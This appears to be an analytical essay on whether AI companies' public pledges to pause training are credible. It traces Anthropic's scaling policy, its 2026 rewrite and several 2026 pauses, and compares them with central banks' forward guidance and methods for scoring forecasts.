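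Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training", during which customers would keep the models they already had. Such arrangements make an institution's promise more credible, though the company did not specify how long a pause its finances should support. Before each training run, it would also prepare an internal forecast of the new model's abilities, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next level. Anthropic therefore planned from the beginning to estimate something close to *t*, but for its executives and board rather than the public, and it explicitly did not treat these forecasts as commitments.

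The exit clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, the company wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It kept the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, but expected most revisions to be incremental. It described the level 3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

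### Ready in time

The pledges became relevant after twenty months, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had reached the level 3 threshold. By then, Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections for any model that the company had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so it applied them. It reserved the right to relax them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

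The protections were ready because Anthropic had started early. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but built them anyway "in anticipation of near future model releases", according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They included classifiers, which are AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. Because the weights are very large, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and give Anthropic a chance to notice.

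Anthropic did not have to pause. If the trigger is a model crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards, it did not occur, so Anthropic met its pledge without anyone learning whether it would have paused. A company unwilling to pause could have released the same model on the same day with the same protections.

The preparation may be weak evidence of resolve to pause, since a company that never intended to pause would have had less reason to hurry. But Karnofsky has argued that policies like this one work even when nobody regards them as ironclad, because companies find it embarrassing to miss a standard they set in public. That embarrassment would also have led a company to prepare even if it privately planned not to pause.

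It is also unclear whether the safeguards were ready. Karnofsky later wrote that people disagreed about what level 3 security meant. Some believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others set a lower bar, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. On the stricter reading, Anthropic had not achieved level 3 security when it released a model that might have needed it. Anthropic itself listed defences against sophisticated insiders among the things it still had to improve.

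Even an admitted shortfall might not have led straight to a pause. Under the version of the policy in force that month, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. That leaves more room for measures short of a pause than the 2023 instruction to stop training before analysing the risk.

The release also raised the question of whether Anthropic had kept its 2023 commitment to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It later named some higher capability thresholds, but according to Williams and Freund it never clearly defined the safeguards for level 4. A reader of the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, puzzled by the difference between reaching level 3 and being treated as if at level 3, asked whether this meant the company had not technically broken its commitment. The distinction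 matters because a company that adds the required safeguards as a precaution can put off the finding that would trigger its other obligations.

### The zone of ambiguity

The 2023 design depended on tests that would show when a model had crossed a threshold. For self-replication, the threshold was a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it.

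Its example was biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests alone were not convincing evidence that it was high. The company backed a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially since more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Karnofsky wrote that nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk from such models.

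This makes it hard to decide when a pledge should require a company to act. A company that must act as soon as it can't show that a model is safe may have to do so long before it has evidence that would persuade a government or a rival, while one that must act only when it can show that a model is dangerous may act too late. Karnofsky came to think it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to have evidence that would convince the world.

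In May 2025 Anthropic could act on the earlier signal at little risk. If the new protections proved unnecessary, it would have spent some money and annoyed customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked. An unnecessary halt to training would cost much more. A company might therefore reasonably add classifiers when it sees a 20 percent chance that its model has crossed a threshold, but refuse to stop training on the same evidence.

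Resolve, *r*, therefore depends on how clear the evidence is. Suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of pausing after an unmistakable crossing but only a 5 percent chance after a doubtful one. If nine crossings in ten are doubtful, its overall *r* is 12.5 percent. Its leaders could have made the pledge sincerely, with the unmistakable case in mind, but they would rarely face that case.

### The rewrite of February 2026

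On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund list the other commitments it dropped. Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards for more than one level ahead, and it moved protection of its weights against theft by states from its own commitments to a set of recommendations for the industry. It also dropped a promise that, once its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had described that promise in its update log as a requirement of the policy. It kept the protections already in place.

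Anthropic had begun to widen the exit clause well before this. According to Williams and Freund, the second version of the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. In 2023, the exception had required something like a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe. Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics by the final removal of the promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

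Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because its own uncertainty about the thresholds made a weak case for others to act, because governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and because one company probably could not meet some of the higher requirements alone. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged its own top security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It still supported a coordinated pause mechanism, and in June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a global one, Axios reported.

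Karnofsky gave a more personal account. Besides the pressure he had felt over risk assessments, he thought the old pledge had distorted the company's planning. In his view, the level 3 target for resisting jailbreaks had worked because it was hard but achievable. The level 4 targets were so far out of reach that staff could either try long shots, which would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the thresholds remained far off. He compared this to a five-kilometre run, in which someone trying to beat their own record will run faster than someone trying to beat the world record. He also worried that focusing on preventing weight theft had drawn effort away from duller security work that would have helped against many more threats.

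He led the rewrite, so he had an interest in making the old policy look bad. But his account also reflects poorly on the company, because he admits that staff had been under pressure to find no danger in their assessments. This makes it more believable than a general complaint about rigid rules.

Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exit clause, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, because a company relying on the exit clause would be tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger. But they also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

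The rewrite's evidence about resolve mainly concerns one step, the chance that a pledge is still in force when its trigger occurs. Anthropic's pledge did not last that long. Anthropic wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal to competitors. Changing it early was more honest and gave regulators time to stop relying on the pledge, but it made a pause no more likely than withdrawing the pledge just before its trigger would have. Anyone who put *r* close to 1 in 2023 for a long pause by Anthropic alone should have lowered it a great deal by March 2026.

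### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

According to Mowshowitz, the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. People argued for weeks about whether the company had broken its word.

Habryka, who had opened the betting market on Anthropic's security commitments, said that the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as ropes bound Ulysses to the mast. He argued that a conditional promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. In his view, Anthropic had left out the condition that turned out to matter most, which was whether its leaders would favor a pause when the time came. He said it should have called the policy an internal document, published for transparency, that made no promises about the future.

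Karnofsky replied that "we can revise anytime" described his experience poorly, since he had begun pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. He also said that exit clauses had always been part of the idea. His own essay on if-then commitments suggested releasing a company from its commitment if someone who wasn't following similar rules was close to building more capable models. Other large projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and he had expected the same of this one. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

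Others at Anthropic distinguish between updating a policy and violating it. Critics reminded Hubinger that he had once insisted the policy made very clear when the company would pause. He answered that his claim was about the text, which was clear, and not about whether Anthropic might change it.

Hubinger's distinction is valid but incomplete. Anthropic had published its procedure for revisions in the first version of the policy, and nobody has shown that it failed to follow that procedure in February 2026. But it had also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, such as a new safety level or a modified test, and removing the promise to pause was a larger change than these.

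Karnofsky's point about exit clauses is stronger for METR's proposal than for Anthropic's policy. As Mowshowitz points out, Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made its commitments, and the exit clause Anthropic wrote in 2023 did not cover ordinary competition. Someone who had read only the policy would have expected Anthropic to stop even if its rivals carried on, while someone who had read Karnofsky's essays would have expected it to continue.

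The year spent on the rewrite matters somewhat, because a promise that takes a year to change binds the company in any emergency that develops faster than that. If a model had unexpectedly crossed a higher threshold in the spring of 2025, the old wording would still have applied. However, the procedure set no minimum time for changes and required only the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic published four more versions in the five months after the rewrite. Those changes were smaller, but they suggest that the company could move quickly if it had to.

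Nobody could release Anthropic from a promise to the public, and one critic said that people had made career decisions because of this one. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in such complaints but had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The fairest verdict may be that Anthropic followed its rules but disappointed expectations it had encouraged. For estimating *r*, it matters more that the company could make the change and did.

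### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's pledge led to no pause while it was in force, and pauses came only after the company had dropped it. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledging that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their work anyway.

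| Company and time | What stopped | Reason given | Did a published threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Some training | A security incident | No |
| OpenAI, August | Some work on its Astra model | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | Arguably |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Security incidents | Apparently not |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard that it had just set | No |

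OpenAI paused in July after an accident rather than a finding about a model's capability, so the pause counts towards *q*, the chance of a pause without a trigger.

The August pause is harder to classify. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). A model is at that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. The company paused some internal work on Astra while it introduced stricter safeguards, and delayed a wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Astra was not involved in the July incident, but the two pauses were close enough together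 that they may have overlapped.

OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, so its framework's rule about halting development at that level did not strictly apply. The rule did apply if read as a precaution, which is how Anthropic had treated its own threshold in May 2025. This is the only pause in the record that a published capability threshold seems to have prompted, so it is the only one with a good case for counting towards *r*.

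Altman presented the pause as a promise kept. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would "take action" if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. That pledge is much vaguer than the one in the framework, because it depends on what OpenAI feels and almost any action would fulfill it. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time, so the same evidence might not lead to a pause again.

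Retaining staff was another reason to pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who helps run the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave without a pause. He still considered the pause a legitimate effort. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took it as a good sign and argued that the delay should last long enough to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than for a fixed period. On 1 September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that the model would soon be released broadly, but that only a limited group of testers could use its full power. By then, OpenAI had begun training a more powerful model.

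Anthropic's summer pause also followed security incidents. But in August, the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

Anthropic's decision in November was different because, according to the passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym quoted, no incident or credible concern about one lay behind the delay. The company refused to start training until it met its new, higher standard, which has the form of a conditional pledge. But it announced the condition and the delay together, so nobody outside the company could have used the condition to predict the delay.

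Amodei did not cite a published threshold, and it is hard to find one that would have applied. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead hardly fits the close race he described. Unless the company had private evidence of a larger lead, this pause also counts towards *q*.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, by about as long that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI, and it might not have stopped if OpenAI had been advancing quickly. Other commenters discussed whether the delay was real. One thought faking it would lose trust for very little gain, and another expected an employee to expose a fake. As of early December, the delay still has several weeks to run.

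### How far four pauses can narrow down *q* and *r*

Between early 2026 and December, companies paused at least three times without a pledge requiring it. Those pauses count towards *q*, so *q* is not zero. A fourth pause, OpenAI's in August, may count towards *r* instead.

The size of *q* is much harder to estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have accumulated nearly ten company-years since September 2023, with three untriggered pauses, or about 0.31 per company per year. If pauses happen independently and at a steady rate, each company has a 27 percent chance of at least one in a given year. But all three pauses happened after June 2026. Counting only July to November, the rate is 2.4 per company per year and the chance is 91 percent. The later period may be a better guide, because the models are more powerful and the companies more worried, or it may just have been an unusual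 few months.

The answer also depends on how long a pause has to be. The record seems to contain no halt to all pretraining that lasted at least three months. This does not show that such pauses are very unlikely, because even if each company had a 27 percent chance of one every year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in this period.

There is less evidence about *r*. Someone who started by treating every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and counted OpenAI's August pause as one trigger followed by one pause, could be 95 percent confident only that *r* was between 16 and 99 percent. This also assumes that the companies were all alike. Without the August case, they would have learned nothing about *r* from the counts. Karnofsky's explanation of why Anthropic gave up its pledge is probably better evidence than either calculation, because it concerns what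 the company's leaders thought they would do.

The counts may also be biased, because outsiders mostly hear about the pauses that companies choose to announce. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave them a reason to look responsible as well as a reason not to fall behind. The pauses were also short, and a company that voluntarily pauses for six weeks may still be unwilling to keep a promise to pause for two years.

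## How central banks have used thresholds and forecasts of their own decisions

Four pauses at two companies are too few to show how well pledges and forecasts work. Central banks have long made both kinds of statement about a decision they take several times a year, and the results are public. They are an imperfect analogy for AI companies, but no other institutions have left such a good record.

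The decision concerns the policy rate, the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets for commercial banks. Other interest rates tend to follow it. Someone lending for five years cares about the policy rate over all five years, so a central bank can make loans cheaper today by persuading lenders that it will keep the rate low for a long time. After the financial crisis of 2008, many countries' policy rates were close to zero, and talking about future rates, which central bankers call forward guidance, was one of the few tools left.

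### Two unemployment thresholds

In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve (2012) was holding its interest rate between 0 and 0.25 percent. It said it expected to keep the rate there at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead and that the public's longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady. Until then it had given a date for how long it expected to keep rates low. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, still expected low rates until at least mid-2015, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Fed to Link Interest, Jobless Rates* (2012), and The MReport noted that the Fed did not project that the thresholds would be met before 2015.

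The Bank of England followed in August 2013. It intended not to raise its rate from 0.5 percent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. Three "knockouts" would void the guidance, and the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013) defines them:

- The Bank's rate-setting committee thinks inflation is more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher in 18 to 24 months.
- The public's medium-term expectations of inflation are no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
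- The Bank's separate committee for financial stability judges that low rates pose a significant threat which regulators can't contain by other means.

The knockouts resemble the exit clauses in AI companies' policies. Only the first includes a number, and even that number came from the Bank's own forecast.

Both banks stressed that reaching the threshold would not lead automatically to a rise. In the words of the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), 7 percent was "a 'threshold', not a 'trigger'", a point at which the committee would think again. (The Bank was using "trigger" for a number that sets off a rise by itself. In the sense that applies to AI companies' pledges, 7 percent was one.)

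| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance announced | December 2012 | August 2013 |
| Unemployment threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| When the bank expected to reach it | 2015 | Even odds by the third quarter of 2016 |
| When unemployment fell below it | April 2014 | February 2014 |
| New guidance announced | March 2014 | February 2014 |
| First rise in the policy rate | December 2015 | November 2017 |

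The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England both kept their pledges not to raise rates while unemployment was above their thresholds. But the thresholds would have been poor forecasts of the first rise, which came twenty months after unemployment reached the threshold in the United States and almost four years after in Britain. The Bank of England's next move was a cut, in August 2016, and it did not raise its rate above 0.5 percent until August 2018, when unemployment was close to 4 percent.

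Central bank thresholds work the opposite way from a pledge to pause. Such a pledge covers what the company does once the trigger occurs (*r*) and leaves open what it does before then (*q*). The Bank of England promised not to act before the trigger and left open what it would do afterwards. A listener could conclude that a rate rise was very unlikely with unemployment at 7.5 percent, but could conclude almost nothing about what would happen at 6.9 percent. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be "We will not start the next training run until our security meets this standard." Anthropic's delay in November 2026 had roughly that form, and the company could meet its standard and still decide to wait.

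### The odds of reaching 7 percent

The Bank of England also published the probability that its condition would be met, which no AI company has done. In August 2013 it judged that unemployment was as likely to reach 7 percent before the third quarter of 2016 as after it. According to New Statesman (2013), in November the Bank put the chance of reaching 7 percent at two in five by the end of 2014, three in five by the end of 2015 and two in three by the end of 2016. Unemployment fell below 7 percent three months later.

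The Bank of England had explained in August that productivity could make its unemployment forecast wrong. If companies produced more per worker as the economy recovered, they would need fewer new staff and unemployment would fall slowly; otherwise it would fall fast. The Bank of England (2014) reported in May that output had kept growing and employment had risen rapidly, with no material improvement in productivity.

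The Bank had published this probability separately from its intentions, so the source of the error was easy to find. The Bank had misjudged the labour market, and its willingness to keep rates low had not changed. A single forecast of when rates would rise would have combined its view of the labour market with its intentions.

The early crossing also showed that a clear threshold does not always determine what a bank should do. Nobody disputed that unemployment had fallen below 7 percent. The Bank had chosen unemployment partly because its measures were, in governor Mark Carney's words, "reliable and well understood". But it cared about unemployment mainly as a sign of spare capacity in the economy, and it concluded that plenty remained. In February 2014 Carney announced a "next phase" of guidance, under which the Bank would aim to eliminate spare capacity in the labour market over two to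 three years, according to Central Banking's *Bank of England unveils forward guidance 'phase two'*. The new guidance was much harder for outsiders to check, because economists have to estimate spare capacity and disagree about the estimates.

The Fed also replaced a numerical threshold with a judgement. In December 2013 it said it would probably keep rates near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. The following March, with unemployment at 6.7 percent, it dropped the threshold and said it would look at a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets. Formally, this allowed it to raise rates slightly sooner, though it plainly did not want to.

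Anthropic had a similar experience with its capability tests. Its models passed them, but the results did not settle whether the models were dangerous. Both institutions had chosen a proxy that became unreliable around the time it was supposed to matter. The British case suggests that better measurement alone would not have solved Anthropic's problem.

### Forecasts of a bank's own rate

A few central banks forecast their own decisions. New Zealand's has published forecasts of a ninety-day interest rate since 1997, Norway's has published forecasts of its policy rate since 2005, and Sweden's Riksbank has done the same since 2007, according to *Forward Guidance*, by the former Riksbank deputy governor Lars Svensson.

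The Federal Reserve has published its "dot plot" since 2012. Each member of its rate-setting committee, including those without a vote that year, marks the interest rate they consider appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. The dots show what each member thinks the committee *should* do, and a member who expects to be outvoted doesn't have to say so. The proposal that each director of an AI company write down a private estimate is similar, except that the directors would be predicting the vote. In December 2021 the median dot for the end of 2022 was 0.9 percent, but the actual rate turned out to be about 4.4 percent.

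The Riksbank's board agrees on a single interest-rate path by majority. In *Monetary policy communication at a crossroads*, Jansson (2026), a Riksbank deputy governor, gives a practical reason for publishing it. A central bank can't forecast inflation without assuming something about interest rates. Before 2007 the Riksbank used the market's assumption, which made the rest of its forecast hard to keep consistent. Since the bank needed a view of its own future rate anyway, it saw no reason to keep that view private.

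Jansson suggests three reasons why so few other central banks publish such a path. Large committees whose members rarely meet find it hard to agree on one. Banks also worry that they will lose prestige when the path turns out wrong, as it nearly always does, and that people will mistake it for a promise and then feel tricked. He insists that the path is "a forecast and not a promise".

### How wrong the Riksbank has been

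The Riksbank's *Account of monetary policy 2025* compares earlier forecasts of the average policy rate in 2025 with the outcome, which was 2.1 percent.

| Forecaster | Average forecast made in 2023 | Average forecast made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Riksbank | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Ministry of Finance | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| National Institute of Economic Research | 2.2% | 2.2% |

In 2023 the Riksbank forecast its own policy rate and was wrong by 1.7 percentage points, while a government research institute, which has no say in setting the rate, was wrong by 0.1. The institute's accuracy was partly luck, because it had also expected the Swedish economy to grow by 3.2 percent in 2025, about twice the actual figure.

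The Riksbank says it cut rates further than it had forecast because the economy recovered more slowly than expected. But inflation in 2025 was 2.6 percent, well above the 1.8 percent it had forecast, and higher inflation normally calls for higher rates. The bank cut anyway because it judged that the causes, some food prices and a change in how statisticians weight the price index, would not last. Knowing the 2025 inflation figure in advance might well have made a forecast of the interest rate less accurate.

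One year is weak evidence, but the longer record shows the same pattern. The Riksbank (2020) compared nine sets of forecasts for 2010 to 2019, adjusting for the advantage of forecasters who published later and so knew more. Its own forecasts were the most accurate for growth and unemployment and about average for inflation. They were the least accurate for its policy rate, which the bank itself sets, and were on average too high. Market prices predicted the rate most accurately.

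Nordström (2020), in *A forecast evaluation of the Riksbank's policy‐rate projections*, also found that the bank's forecasts of its own policy rate were less accurate than market pricing between 2007 and 2019, mainly because of the years 2010 to 2014. Nordström discusses a possible link between the forecast errors and the bank's policy in those years, when it arguably kept rates higher than inflation alone justified because it feared financial instability. In its ten-year review, summarised in *Good experiences of the repo-rate path*, the Riksbank instead blamed the financial crisis and falling interest rates around the world, which had misled other central banks too. It conceded that the forecasts had "not been particularly accurate" but thought they had improved its internal work and made its policy easier to discuss.

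Jansson goes further and calls the errors a feature, because a bank that stuck to its forecast path while the economy changed would be doing its job badly. This is a good defence of any single error, but a weaker one for a decade in which the forecasts were too high on average, since random surprises should have pushed the rate up about as often as down. A long global fall in rates could explain the pattern, as could a tendency to forecast the policy one hopes to return to. A company forecasting its own pauses might share that tendency.

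The largest recent error was in the other direction, with the Riksbank forecasting too low a rate. Through 2021 and early 2022 it forecast that its rate would stay at zero until well into 2024, according to an evaluation for the Swedish parliament (Riksdag 2026). It raised the rate in April 2022, two months after its last such forecast, because inflation had jumped above 6 percent.

Since March 2024 the bank has concentrated on the next three quarters of its three-year path, where it has more information, and has treated the rest as closer to an assumption. It also attaches conditions. In June 2024 it wrote that it could cut the rate two or three times in the second half of the year if the inflation outlook stayed the same, and it went on to cut four times. Its reports now routinely include alternative scenarios, which are forecasts of *r* rather than promises and give figures for what the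 bank would expect to do if, say, inflation rose faster.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano, economists with ties to the Federal Reserve, gave the two kinds of guidance their usual names in a 2012 paper, "Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance". Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and what the central bank will probably do. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a future action, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka used the same story, calling the hero Ulysses, to describe what Anthropic's employees had told him about their policy.

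A central bank may want to commit to its future policy when interest rates are already at zero. By promising to keep rates there even after the economy has recovered, and to accept somewhat higher inflation for a while, it can encourage people to borrow and spend now. Once the economy recovers, though, the promise has already had its effect and the bank would rather raise rates. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It resembles Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a person is paid for intending to drink a toxin and has no reason to drink it after receiving the money.

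The distinction matters because the same words can be good or bad news. "We expect to keep rates near zero until 2015" is encouraging if the bank means that it will keep supporting the economy after conditions improve. If the bank means that it expects the economy to be weak until 2015, a business might sensibly put off hiring.

The thresholds that the Fed and the Bank of England announced in 2012 and 2013 were conditional, but they were mostly Delphic rather than Odyssean. Both banks were mainly explaining how they would normally react, though in a form that sounded like a promise. The Fed wrote only that it "currently anticipates" low rates, and reserved the right to consider other information. The Bank of England said what it "intends" to do and kept three ways out. Jansson, however, cites the British threshold as guidance with an element of promise, and calls it "not entirely successful".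 Specialists can evidently disagree about whether a central bank has bound itself, even when they have the full text.

Australia's central bank gave both a threshold and a forecast. In 2021 it said it would not raise its rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 percent, and that in its central scenario this would not happen before 2024. It raised the rate in May 2022. The bank could argue that it had kept its promise, because inflation had risen sooner than it expected, but many borrowers remembered only the date. Its governor, Philip Lowe, later said he was sorry if people had acted on what the bank had said. According to the Riksdag evaluation, Sweden avoided some of this trouble because the Riksbank had been publishing and revising its rate path since 2007, so the public was used to seeing it change.

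The same evaluation describes a bank that did bind itself. During the pandemic, the Riksbank announced unconditional purchases of fixed amounts of bonds over fixed periods. By the time its corporate bond programme began in September 2020, the market strains that had prompted it had eased. The bank still bought the bonds, arguably to protect its credibility.

### Which kind moves expectations

The best evidence on whether people believe a central bank's forecasts of its own decisions comes from Sweden. When the Riksbank published a new interest-rate path that differed from what traders had expected, they moved their expectations for roughly the next year and a half towards it, but by less than half the difference. They were right to discount the path, given its record against market pricing over those years.

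In *The Tyranny of the Tenths*, Andersson and Jonung (2019) studied interest-rate expectations among various groups in Swedish society from 2007 to 2018. They concluded that the Riksbank's forecast path for its own interest rate had not influenced those expectations in any systematic and significant way. They also thought the path had harmed discussion within the bank's board. They blamed the Riksbank's inability to forecast its own rate three years ahead.

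The Riksdag evaluation reports that a later study, by Almerud and colleagues (2024), found much stronger effects between 2020 and 2024. The study looked at announcements that surprised the market, and scaled the surprise to a one-percentage-point rise in the two-year swap rate, a market price that reflects expected policy over two years. The policy rate then gradually rose, peaking about 0.75 points above its normal level after 18 months, and inflation fell. The evaluation interprets this as a sign that the guidance was very credible. However, the method measures guidance by the market's reaction, so an announcement that everyone ignored would hardly count. The results show that traders who reacted were mostly right to do so, but traders may still have ignored much of the other guidance.

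Fair comparisons between conditions and dates are harder to find. Michael Ehrmann and colleagues came close in 2019, when they measured how far government bond yields in several countries jumped after economic news surprised investors. Guidance that people believe should make these jumps smaller, because a single month's figures are then less likely to change the path of interest rates. Guidance generally did so, but the jumps grew when it named a date only a short way off. The study compares the forms of guidance but doesn't compare how firmly each bank had committed itself.

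In 2019, Philippe Andrade and colleagues examined how American professional forecasters had interpreted the dates through which the Fed said, between mid-2011 and the end of 2012, that it expected to keep rates low. Nearly all of them came to expect low rates. But some became more optimistic about growth and inflation, as if the Fed had promised to keep rates low (an "Odyssean" reading), while others became more pessimistic, as if it had warned of a weak economy (a "Delphic" one). An AI company that announced a 30 percent chance of pausing could expect its audience to be similarly divided over what the announcement meant.

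### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

The Riksbank held 66 scheduled rate meetings between 2015 and 2025, enough for outsiders to measure the errors in its rate forecasts and for the public to learn that those forecasts change. Frontier AI companies have paused only a handful of times, for different reasons and under policies they kept rewriting, so people have had little chance to learn how far to discount what the companies say. A central bank can also correct a slightly wrong rate at its next meeting, whereas a company that trains or releases a dangerous model may not be able to undo the harm.

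Central banks also use public data for their main conditions. The unemployment rate, for example, is published by national statistics offices, which have no stake in the level of interest rates. These offices can make mistakes. In autumn 2019, Sweden's statistics office discovered serious quality problems in its labour survey and had to revise its figures for 2018 and 2019. But the Riksbank could not have arranged the error for its own benefit. AI companies, by contrast, usually run the tests that determine whether their own conditions have been met.

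A central bank's legal mandate also makes its decisions easier to predict. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target at 2 percent, and American law gives the Fed its goals of maximum employment and stable prices. Someone who knows the bank's goal and can observe the economy can make a fair guess at its next move without any guidance. AI companies have no comparable mandate for weighing safety against revenue, so outsiders must rely much more on what the companies choose to tell them.

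No rival can take over a central bank's job while it delays a decision. The Bank of England attached three knockouts, or conditions that would end its guidance, and none depended on the Federal Reserve's actions.

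## How each kind of statement can be held to account

An AI company that talks publicly about pausing can forecast badly, or it can pledge something and then not do it. Central banks have faced both criticisms. The Riksbank overestimated its own interest rate, on average, for a decade, and its critics concluded it was a poor forecaster. Australia's central bank got one date wrong, and many borrowers felt it had broken its word.

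One outcome almost never shows that a thirty percent forecast was wrong, so a critic needs a long run of forecasts. A single case is enough to show that a company broke a pledge, but the critic has to prove every detail of that case.

A company can also lie with either kind of statement. If its executives privately put the chance of a pause at 2 percent but publish a figure of 30 percent, they have deceived their audience even if a pause then happens. The outcome can't reveal the lie, but emails, minutes or witnesses might.

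### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade weather forecasts that forecasters of all sorts now use. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A company that forecast a 30 percent chance of pausing would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it paused and 0.3² = 0.09 if it didn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25.

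Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the company's true estimate is 30 percent. If it publishes that figure, its expected score is 0.21, where lower is better. If it publishes 5 percent to calm its investors, then by its own estimate it has a 70 percent chance of scoring close to 0 and a 30 percent chance of scoring 0.90, which raises its expected score to 0.27. Every other false figure also gives a worse expected score than 30 percent.

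A score is most useful for comparing forecasters who answered the same question on the same day. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that one prediction market's price for a pause by Anthropic fell from about a third to about 2 percent. If no pause comes, the early price will score 0.11 and the late one 0.0004, but the late traders were forecasting over a much shorter period. A company's forecast would be worth comparing with the market price on the day it was published. The Riksbank did worse than the market in that kind of comparison, and it would be useful to know whether an AI company's inside knowledge helped it do better.

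### Five years without a pause

Suppose one analyst thinks a company has a 5 percent chance of pausing in any given year, another thinks the chance is 30 percent, and five years pass without a pause. The probability of that outcome is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, if the first analyst is right, and 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, if the second is right. The outcome is about 4.6 times as likely under the lower figure, so someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would, even after five years, be only 82 percent confident in the lower one.

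| Record | Annual chance it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no pause | 5% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Five years, no pause | 5% | 4.6 to 1 |
| Ten years, no pause | 5% | 21 to 1 |
| Five years, a pause in one of them | 30% | 1.8 to 1 |

The arithmetic also assumes that the years are independent, but they probably are not, since the same directors may face the same investors and rivals throughout. If one lasting cause, such as a chief executive who would never agree to stop, rules out a pause in every year, five years without a pause are hardly more informative than one.

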